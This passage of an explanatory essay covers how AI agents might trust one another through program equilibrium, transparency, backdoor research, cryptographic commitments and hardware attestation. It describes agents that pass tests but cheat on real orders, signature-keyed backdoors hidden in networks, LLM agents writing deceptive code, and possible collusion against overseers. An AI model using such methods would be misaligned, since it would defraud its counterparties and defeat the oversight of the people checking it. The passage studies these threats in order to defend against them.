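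A smaller e lets defectors exploit the program less often but makes it slower, since the average number of simulations is (1 − e)/e, or 99 when e is 0.01. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise when it faces a program of this kind and skip most of the repeated simulations.

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
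|---|---|---|---|
| Code-matching | Both defect | Defects and gets 3 | Both defect |
| Proof-based, with a high enough limit | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Simulation-based | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Cooperates with probability e |

The buyer and the supplier can use different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a simulation-based program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other. The simulator is written to cooperate if the prover does, and the prover is written to cooperate if it can prove that the simulator will. So if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, then it does cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. The code-matching program is still incompatible with both.

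With more than two players, simulations can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that a program with two opponents has to simulate both, so each simulation starts 2(1 − e) new ones on average, where e is the probability that a program acts without simulating. If e is 0.1, the average is 1.8. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Somebody then has to provide that sequence, and every designer has to use it.

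The same paper gives a reason to prefer simulation to proof. Proving anything useful about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, but a program with a copy of the network can still run it.

### The benefit of the doubt

FairBot defects unless it has proof that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never exploits another program, because it defects only when it has proof that the other program is defecting.

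Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when their limits are high enough, even though CUPOD seems the more trusting program. The argument is the same as before with the two actions swapped. Each copy searches for a proof that the other will defect, and Löb's theorem ensures that both find one. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which means that a designer has to choose the right outcome for the program to try to prove.

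Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In November 2026, a group led from ETH Zurich proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever length limit the two share (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). If the supplier in the trade submits CUPOD and the buyer submits DUPOC, the supplier ships the goods and gets 0, while the buyer keeps its money and gets 3.

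Their proof relies on symmetry:

1. The programs' code and the axioms do not mention payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are only two labels. Swapping the labels throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the labels turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. The result is the same match with the players' places exchanged.
3. If both programs cooperated, the match with swapped labels would have both of them defecting. But it is the same match, so this is impossible. They cannot both defect either, for the same reason.
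4. One program therefore cooperates while the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must be the one that defects.

Earlier work did not specify the axioms and assumed that they had certain convenient properties. Duclaux and colleagues chose a particular set, Peano arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions, and proved the properties they needed. They then formalized the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and statements themselves. To rely on the results, a reader has to examine ten basic definitions but not the proofs. The work also overturned a published example by Critch and colleagues about a program that turned out to defect against everyone.

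The researchers studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs and determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an open question in logic about how long certain proofs have to be. Suppose a program searches for a proof, defects if it finds one, and cooperates if it doesn't. To establish that this program will cooperate, DUPOC must prove, within its own limit, that the search fails. Such a proof may be too long, so DUPOC might defect against a program that was going to cooperate, even after reading all of that program's code.

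### What takes the place of sincerity

The supplier's promise to ship was worthless because the supplier still had to decide whether to ship after making it. When the supplier submits a program instead, the buyer's program reads the same code that determines whether the supplier ships. That code is a conditional commitment, so the buyer doesn't have to judge whether the supplier is sincere.

Each program conditions its action on what the other program will do, regardless of any claims written in the other's code. If the supplier's designer adds the comment "this program will always ship", the proof-based and simulation-based programs ignore it because it does not change the output. The code-matching program compares all the text, including comments, but only to check whether the two programs are identical and will therefore do the same thing.

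Programs that look for reassuring words in an opponent's code are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries checked for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway. Checking for words brought back the problem of cheap talk, because a program can contain a word without being committed to cooperating.

Language models can often tell what a program does without relying on comments or descriptive names. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the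 code with a meaningless string. This is good evidence that the model was following the logic, but an agent that misjudges one program in eight has much weaker grounds for relying on another program than a proof would give it. The models could also write strategies for the game. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code, but did not earn much more than their opponents.

Two FairBots with high enough limits are the kind of case the bypass claim requires. Each side gets 2, and code, axioms and a proof fully explain why. The buyer's program has a reason to expect delivery, but it derived that reason itself, and the supplier's side does not owe it a reason. Neither program has to take the other at its word or regard it as entitled to anything, unless depending on another's code in this way already counts as a form of recognition.

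The case assumes that the axioms are sound, that the code each program reads is the code that runs, and that neither designer can replace a program after seeing the other's. A mathematician can examine the axioms, but no proof about source code can show that the supplier's server is running that code.

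## When inspection does not reveal conduct

Two FairBots can rely on each other because each has the other's full code and can work out what that code will do. A buyer that inspects a real supplier's agent may be worse off in four ways:

- It may not have the code. The supplier might release only test results, or the name of the model its agent runs on.
- It may have the code but be unable to interpret it, as with the billions of numbers in a large neural network.
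- It may understand the code in general but be unable to predict what the agent will do with one particular order.
- It may not know whether the code on display is the code that runs. Better reading cannot fix this, though cryptography and secure hardware can help.

### A belief in place of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also model an inspector who does not have the code. Each side submits a program from a finite list known to both. Each program then receives a *belief* instead of the other's source code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on the list. For example, the buyer's program might receive the belief "70% FairBot, 30% a program that always defects".

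A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. If that belief always assigns 100% probability to the program actually submitted, the buyer's program in effect reads the supplier's code. If the belief is the same whatever the supplier submits, the buyer's program gets no information about that code, and the two sides face the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

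The researchers also give each program a *caution* level between 0 and 1. The program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their probabilities add up to at least its caution level. Given the belief above, a FairBot with caution 0.6 cooperates and one with caution 0.8 defects. The less cautious one has lost FairBot's protection against exploitation, because a defector might have produced the same belief.

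### The 1,001st order

Cooperation in the program game was stable because a supplier that switched to a defecting program also changed what the buyer's program read. Under partial transparency, such a switch may not change what the buyer's program can see. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it chooses and leaves the other player's belief unchanged.

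Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game adds nothing. Its equilibrium outcomes in pure strategies, where neither side picks its program at random, are exactly those of the original game. For the buyer and the supplier, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose both programs cooperate in equilibrium, so each side gets 2.
2. The supplier has another program that keeps the goods but produces the same belief.
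3. The buyer's program acts only on its belief, so it still pays.
4. The supplier now gets 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

If only one side cooperates, that side can switch in the same way and get 1 instead of 0. This leaves mutual defection.

Suppose, for example, that the buyer cannot see the code but can send the supplier's agent 1,000 test orders, and the agent ships every time. Another agent could ship on the same 1,000 orders and keep the goods on all others, including the 1,001st, which is the real order. Both agents have the same test record, so the buyer has to treat them alike, and the supplier does better by submitting the dishonest one. More tests will not help if the agent can tell a test from a real order. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

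Tests are more useful if the agent cannot tell them from real orders. Suppose the buyer draws its 1,000 tests at random from the same pool as real orders, after the supplier has fixed its agent. An agent that cheats on 1% of orders passes every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. One that cheats on 0.1% of orders passes with probability about 37%. Random tests therefore limit how often an agent can cheat, but it can still cheat on rare orders, which may be the most valuable ones.

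The bypass claim therefore holds only if what each agent knows about the other changes when the other's conduct changes. Otherwise the buyer needs some other reason to expect delivery, such as a deposit, a third party's assurance or the supplier's word.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested their model on eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, two are DUPOC and CUPOD, and four simulate the opponent against simple programs before deciding. Each program scored 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored −1.

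With the code fully visible, the game had equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both sides cooperated with probability 11/18. In simulations where programs that earned more than average became more common, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

Next they blurred the information by spreading each belief over programs similar to the real one. Programs counted as similar in one version if they took the same actions against most opponents, and in the other if their source code had a similar structure. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, and tried 101 levels from 0 to 1.

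Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and similarity based on actions, every equilibrium was mutual defection at transparency 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it.

| Caution level | Transparency needed, similarity by actions | Transparency needed, similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
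| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except at a few low levels of transparency, where they cycled without settling. Caution protects a program from exploitation, but a program that requires certainty cooperates only under full transparency.

The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs. No two of them take the same actions against all eight opponents, so none can be mistaken for another. The condition for the theorem therefore fails as soon as transparency is above zero. A real supplier could write a program to resemble a cooperative one, which might raise the thresholds or remove them. The results also assume one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there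 is no single threshold.

The researchers worry that AI agents could collude in this way against the people overseeing them, and they suggest that limiting what agents know about each other could prevent it.

### Rice's theorem

Even a buyer that has the code may be unable to tell what it will do. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published what is now called Rice's theorem. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, such as shipping the goods at some point, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

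No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever ships. Suppose one could. Take any program M and write a new one that first runs M and then ships. The new program ships exactly when M finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts Rice's theorem among the practical hurdles for program equilibrium. This hurdle is smaller than it sounds, because the buyer does not need a method that works for every program. FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so the theorem may lead it to defect against some honest partners but does not expose it to dishonest ones.

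A marketplace could also restrict which programs it admits. Duclaux and colleagues require every program on their list to finish and choose an action against any opponent. Anyone with enough computing time can then find out what a program does against a given opponent by running it.

Even when an inspector can read a program's code, limits on its proof search can prevent it from establishing some facts about what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that it will defect against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so if the axioms are sound, no such proof exists and the program defects. A person can see this in a minute, but a program that searches the same axioms with the same limit will never prove it.

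An agent's conduct is harder to predict from its code in real trade than in the program game. In the game, the supplier's program reads only the buyer's program, and the buyer knows what that program contains. A real agent would also read stock records, prices and messages that did not exist when the buyer inspected it. The buyer would have to know how the agent responds to everything it might read, and running it on one input would not show that.

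### Reading a neural network

Most AI agents now run on neural networks. A network's learned numbers, called weights, determine what it does just as source code determines what an ordinary program does, but they contain no line such as "if the buyer is bound to pay, ship". Lin and colleagues describe weights as incomprehensible to other agents because there are millions of them, they have no readable structure, and different sets can produce the same behaviour.

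Size also makes it hard for neural networks to inspect each other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself or larger. But most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help agents reason about one another, but say this work still has to be done before the theory can apply to large language models. The buyer also needs more than a description of the network's parts, because finding the part that represents delivery dates would not show that the agent intends to deliver on time.

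Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having a language model write the agent's strategy as ordinary source code, which other language models can read. They tested this on simple coordination games and on a grid world where agents gather food together. The model that writes the code is as opaque as before, but if the program alone controls shipping, the buyer only has to understand the program. However, the program can't draw on the model's judgement when something unexpected happens.

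### Behaviour that a designer has hidden

A designer can also hide behaviour deliberately, and cryptographers have proved that inspectors cannot always find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The company builds in a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount. The bank's accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor, because such applications almost never turn up by chance.

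The company can build a backdoor using a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a component to the network that changes the output when the input contains a valid signature. An inspector who can only query the network would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour. This method works for any network, but someone who examines the weights might notice the extra component.

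Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that go undetected when someone inspects the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, but hides a pattern in the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To tell these from truly random numbers, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. The proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than language models.

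*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some deep networks. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. A dishonest trainer knows a secret change that it can make to any input with hardly any effect on the output. The honest and backdoored networks are statistically so similar that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Honestly trained networks also have pairs of inputs that differ by such a change, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in knowing the change, and no inspection of the network can reveal what its trainer knows.

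A supplier could use a signature backdoor against the buyer. For example, its agent could read the supplier's stock records and ship the goods in every test. When a valuable order arrives, the supplier hides a signature in the last digits of a record, and the agent withholds the goods. The theorem about undetectable deviations requires two programs that look exactly alike. The backdoored agent and an honest one look alike only to inspectors with realistic computing power, but the supplier has the same incentive to cheat.

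A buyer that insists on proof of good conduct avoids this problem, but it may have to turn away honest suppliers too. It cannot easily prove that an honest network has no backdoor, because the proof would distinguish that network from a backdoored one, and an inspector cannot do that for the networks covered by these results.

Other results favour the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples. Training on these examples produces a network that recognises the trigger. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to obtain a recogniser too, so the attacker cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and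 resisted reconstruction. These results are little help to the buyer, who would first need examples of the trigger. A supplier that trains its own agent is also not limited to influencing labels, since it can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each new u leads to different calculations, and the program gets most of them right. The user can therefore make errors rare by repeating this and taking the most common answer, without finding out which inputs the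 program gets wrong.

The method relies on the known structure of addition. The same researchers have versions for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of formula, but deciding whether to ship a particular order probably isn't such a task. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a more general limit on defending against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers. When computing power is limited, this defence is easier than learning the network's function from scratch. But it is impossible if the functions are rich enough to allow *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. This is another reason to restrict agents to simple programs.

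### Cooperation between similar agents

A little information can be enough for agents to cooperate if it is the right information. In the model by Oesterheld and colleagues, each agent sees only a number indicating how different the two agents' decision rules are. Each designer chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

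If both designers choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both agents always cooperate. Suppose the supplier lowers its threshold to 1 − d, with d no greater than one half. The gap is now d, so

- the supplier's agent cooperates if d + noise is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d;
- the buyer's agent cooperates if d + noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − d.

In the original trade, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the other side cooperates. The supplier gains 2d by cooperating less often but loses 2d because the buyer also cooperates less often, so it breaks even. If each item were worth 3 to its recipient instead of 2, the supplier would lose 3d and be worse off by d. A threshold below one half adds to the loss. A threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because the supplier's agent would still always cooperate while the buyer's would cooperate less often.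 It is therefore an equilibrium for both sides to set a threshold of 1.

More generally, the researchers prove that any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if it gives each player at least what the other side cannot prevent it from getting, which is 1 in the original trade. This holds even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. One bit can therefore replace the whole source code, provided that the bit changes when a player switches to a program that would exploit the other.

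They also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating and defecting were complicated functions that the networks had to learn. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection −5. When two networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.3 over 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.8. These networks cooperated almost fully before they trained against each other, but partly unlearned it during that training.

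Someone or something has to provide the number. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator, or agents that can see that they come from the same code base. If the supplier could fake similarity, the buyer would again be unable to detect its deviations. The buyer therefore relies on whoever measures the difference, and the relocation claim would apply here if that party had to be sincere or answerable to the buyer.

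### Language models as readers and authors of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models, the best of which predicted cooperation correctly for 88% of programs. Weaker models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

They also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one, and the programs could read each other's current code during play. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible,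 and others to deceive when it was to their advantage.

The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round. In later rounds, the agents mostly wrote new programs that already included their responses to the opponent's earlier code and moves. A second model, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of these later strategies showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mainly wrote defences, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat.

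The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate competition between the three types over many generations. Agents that only maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were stable, so readable code did not by itself eliminate deception.

One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the Coin Game and to hide this with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program had neither the comments nor the decoy. The prediction code was visible under bland names such as "score_after", and a careful reader could have found it, so it was much easier to detect than a cryptographic backdoor would be.

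In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on a text beforehand. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. This approach might avoid the fragility of code matching, but the experiment does not show how much the comparison contributed to cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating in the first round and using tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would have cooperated throughout without reading any code.

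## Cryptographic commitments, proofs and attestation

A supplier can still cheat a buyer that fully understands the supplier's code. It could replace its program after seeing the buyer's, run different code from what it showed the buyer, or feed the program false stock records. Cryptography offers some protection against each, but that protection always depends on an assumption about mathematics, hardware or the honesty of a third party.

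### Binding and hiding

A *commitment scheme* lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares it to a locked box that the sender hands over at once and unlocks later by sending the key. The scheme needs two properties:

- *Binding* means that the sender cannot open the commitment to any value except the original one.
- *Hiding* means that the receiver learns nothing about the value until the sender opens the commitment.

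No commitment scheme can guarantee both that the value stays hidden and that the sender can't change it if the sender and receiver have unlimited computing power. If only one value fits the commitment, the receiver can find it by trying every possibility. If several values fit, the sender can find a second one and switch to it. At least one of the two guarantees therefore depends on practical limits on computing power.

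### Flipping a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines that Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. Bob worries that if he calls heads, Alice could lie and say it was tails. A simple modern solution uses a *hash function* H, a public procedure that turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Nobody should be able to work back from the output to the input, or find two inputs with the same output.

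1. Alice picks a bit, 0 or 1, and a long random string. She sends Bob the hash of the two together.
2. Bob calls 0 or 1.
3. Alice opens the commitment by sending the bit and the string.
4. Bob hashes them himself and checks that the result matches what Alice sent first. If it does, he wins if he called the bit correctly and loses if he didn't.

One honest player is enough to make the coin fair. If Alice picks her bit at random, Bob can only guess, because the hash hides it. If Bob calls at random, he wins half the time whatever Alice picked, because she cannot change her bit after hearing him.

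Without the random string, Bob would always win, because he could compute H(0) and H(1), see which one Alice had sent, and call accordingly. In general, according to lecture notes from Stanford University, the hash of a message alone is not a commitment, because the message may be too easy to guess. A supplier that hashed only its price would have the same problem, since the buyer could try every plausible price.

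Rotem proves limits on what either player can gain by trying inputs. If the string has 256 random bits, Bob's chance of calling correctly after q tries exceeds one half by at most q/(2²⁵⁶ − q). Alice's chance of finding two ways to open one commitment is at most (q² + 1)/2²⁵⁶. Her limit grows faster with q because any two matching outputs are enough. With 2⁸⁰ tries (about 10²⁴), the limit is about 1 in 10⁵³ for Bob and 1 in 10²⁹ for Alice.

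The proofs treat H as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is. Rotem says that nothing formally justifies applying the result to a real hash function, and cryptographers have built artificial schemes that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real one. As of 2023, though, nobody had broken a natural scheme proved secure in this way.

Blum's own version relied on factoring instead of a hash. Bob multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n. Alice squares a secret number and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 77 and Alice sends 4. Her number could be 2 or 9, since 81 also leaves a remainder of 4. A quick calculation sorts such numbers into two types, and 2 and 9 are of different types. Bob guesses the type of Alice's number, and no amount of computing power would help him, because both types fit. Alice could cheat only if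 she knew both numbers, which is as hard as factoring n, because knowing both would reveal a factor. In this example, their difference is 7, a factor of 77. Blum did not expect the factors to stay secret for more than five years, so he set a time limit on lawsuits over past coin flips.

### The loser who hangs up

Alice knows the result as soon as Bob makes his guess, before he knows it. If she has lost and 10 is at stake, she loses 10 by opening the commitment and nothing by hanging up. Binding doesn't prevent this, because it only stops her from opening the commitment to a different bit.

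Blum proposed that Alice and Bob sign their messages so that a judge can force either of them to finish. He thought a computer could do the judge's job. Another solution is for Alice to post a deposit, D, which she forfeits if she refuses to open. If she has lost, opening costs her 10 and refusing costs her D, so she prefers to open if D is more than 10, prefers to refuse if it is less, and is indifferent if it is exactly 10. If the forfeited deposit goes to Bob and is at least 10, he also gets at least what he would have won. Bob doesn't need to post a deposit because he has learned nothing about the result when his turn comes, so he gains nothing by going silent.

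Alice's hash commits her to a value. It restricts what she can later claim to have picked, but not what she does. The deposit commits her to an action. If the supplier hashes the sentence "I will ship" and reveals it a week later, the buyer knows that the supplier hasn't changed the sentence, but the hash adds no penalty for failing to ship.

Commitments to values help in the program game. Each designer can send a hash of their program combined with a random string, and reveal both only after receiving the other's hash, so neither can tailor their program to the other's. But the hash does not show which program the supplier's server later runs.

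### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the supplier could commit to its bank balance and prove that the number is above £1 million without disclosing it.

A step in Blum's protocol shows how this is possible. If Bob chooses bad primes, all the numbers that fit a given remainder have the same type, and he can work out that type and always call correctly. Alice needs to know that he hasn't done this, but he cannot show her the primes, because she could then cheat. They proceed as follows:

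1. Bob squares a random number and sends Alice the remainder.
2. Alice picks one of the two types at random and asks for a number of that type that fits.
3. Bob, who knows the primes, works one out and sends it.

They run 80 of these tests side by side. If the primes are bad, only one type fits each remainder, so Bob fails each test with probability one half. His probability of passing all 80 is then 1/2⁸⁰, less than one in a trillion trillion. Alice sees only remainders and numbers that fit them, which she could have produced herself, so the tests don't help her find the primes.

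This convinces only Alice, because a third party who sees the record cannot tell whether she and Bob staged it. The prover can make a proof that anyone can check by hashing its own earlier messages to produce the challenges, instead of waiting for a verifier to choose them. The proof then also depends on the hash function behaving like a random one.

The verifier may also need to know who set up the system. In the Pedersen commitment scheme, which Rotem describes, the commitment to a value x is c = gʳhˣ, where r is random and g and h are public. Suppose the sender knows a number a for which h = gᵃ. Then c is g to the power r + ax, and the sender can open it to any other value y by announcing r + a(x − y) in place of r. The buyer should therefore not let the supplier choose h unless the supplier can show that it chose h without knowing a.

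Even a flawless proof establishes only a relation between numbers. In the bank example, the buyer knows that the committed number is above a million, but the proof doesn't show that the number came from a bank.

### Smart contracts

Alice's deposit needs a holder that will neither keep it nor return it too early, such as a smart contract. This is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers that each run the program's code and check the result. Alice sends the contract her deposit and her hash. If she then sends a matching bit and string before the deadline, the contract returns the deposit. Otherwise, it pays the deposit to Bob. *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) showed how to build such timed commitments on Bitcoin.

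Anyone who reads the ledger can confirm that the contract followed its code, as long as the cryptography is sound and attackers don't control most of the network. The code may still not do what the parties wanted, as happened in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund.

The coin flip suits a smart contract because the contract can check everything relevant by calculation, but it cannot check whether a truck has arrived. Suppose the buyer locks its payment in a contract that pays the supplier when a delivery report comes in, and refunds the buyer if none does. If the reports are accurate, the supplier gets 2 by shipping and 1 by keeping the goods, so it ships and both sides get 2. But a supplier that can fake the report keeps the goods, collects the payment and gets 3, just as if it had defected against a buyer that paid. The buyer therefore has to rely on whoever reports the delivery, a source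 of outside data that engineers call an *oracle*.

### Attestation

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a device or institution that certain code is running or a certain fact holds. For code, the device is usually a processor with a *secure enclave*, a protected area that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that an enclave lets one company, such as Microsoft, run the chip while another, such as Intel, secures it and the customer controls the data.

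The buyer can use an enclave to check which program the supplier's agent is running:

1. The chip loads the program into the enclave and computes its hash.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The buyer checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the program it has read.

The signature shows anyone who trusts the manufacturer that a genuine chip loaded this program, provided the key has never left the chip and the enclave keeps intruders out. The FairBot case lacked such an attestation. With a proof about the code and an attestation that the server runs it, the buyer has reason to expect the supplier's program to decide to ship. The buyer must still assume that the warehouse follows the program's decisions and that the program's stock records are accurate.

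### Proving that steel is green

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, one of CCTI's founders, takes up the objection that cryptography proves things only about numbers. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, answers it with the example of a company that makes steel using hydrogen and renewable electricity instead of a blast furnace. A laboratory might identify the process from a sample of the steel, but not how much carbon went into producing the hydrogen and the electricity. The company's purchases can supply that evidence:

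1. The company downloads its transactions from its bank and uses a tool such as TLSNotary to prove that the bank's website really sent them.
2. It links each payment to a digital invoice, with data on the product and its emissions.
3. The sellers of the hydrogen and electricity provide similar proofs about their own production, and so on up the supply chain.
4. The company proves that it is not reselling high-emission steel from another producer.
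5. A single zero-knowledge proof combines the evidence. It shows that the company bought plenty of green hydrogen and renewable electricity but no coke, the fuel for blast furnaces, without disclosing the records.

The proof can also draw on signed sensor readings, authenticated emails, government websites that confirm a company's identity, and digital certificates from certification bodies. Kleppmann acknowledges that the method requires trust in the bank's web certificate and in the sensors. The other kinds of evidence require similar trust in their sources.

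| Evidence | What the cryptography shows | What the buyer still has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | The bank's website sent this list | The bank's records are right, and the certificate really belongs to the bank |
| Invoices | The invoice goes with this payment | The seller described the goods and emissions correctly |
| Sensor readings | A particular device signed them | The device works, and somebody installed it in the right place |
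| Company identity | A government website displayed it | The official register is accurate |
| Certificates | The certification body issued them | The body inspected properly |
| Combined proof | The conclusion follows from the evidence | The rules for drawing the conclusion are sound |

The hardest part to prove is that the company bought no coke. Records from one bank account cannot rule out a second account, and a sister company could have made the purchase. An auditor or a tax authority would have to confirm that the list of accounts is complete. The supplier would have the same difficulty proving that it is financially stable, because a bank balance does not reveal debts to lenders outside the records.

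CCTI describes its goal as verification "without trusted intermediaries". The method would remove the need for an auditor who reads everybody's confidential files, but it would still depend on trusting the institutions in the table. It would make fraud harder, because the company, which today can simply make a false claim, would have to corrupt its bank or hide purchases from it. The bank keeps its records for other purposes and has little interest in whether steel is green.

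The buyer merely relies on a sensor, but a certification body asserts that something is true, and others can demand its reasons. If the proof fails without that assertion, the certification body is the kind of step the relocation claim requires.

### What researchers have shown so far

CCTI is part of Scaling Trust, an ARIA programme with nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build tools, including CCTI, Marro's project to automate the design of protocols between agents, and a project that embeds watermarks in robots' movements. Two other teams work on theory. One is studying whether AI itself can guarantee confidentiality, and the other is developing models that learn to produce checkable proofs alongside their answers. The resulting tools and agents will compete against one another in an ARIA competition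 called the Arena.

The steel example is still a plan, but Kleppmann and a doctoral student have worked out a simpler case. Their paper *Emission Impossible* shows how a data centre could prove to each customer how much carbon their computing caused. The method counts only emissions from electricity and omits others, such as those from making the hardware, though Kleppmann reports that later work is removing such simplifications. CCTI also intends to use prototypes based on language models to measure how much cryptographic proofs help distrustful agents reach agreement. As of October 2026 the project was only getting started, and nobody had yet tested its central hypothesis.

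### Attacks on secure hardware

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on secure enclaves. All of them require physical access to the server.

- *Battering RAM* extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, warned that the attack leaves no trace and is hard to fix because the flaw is in the hardware design.
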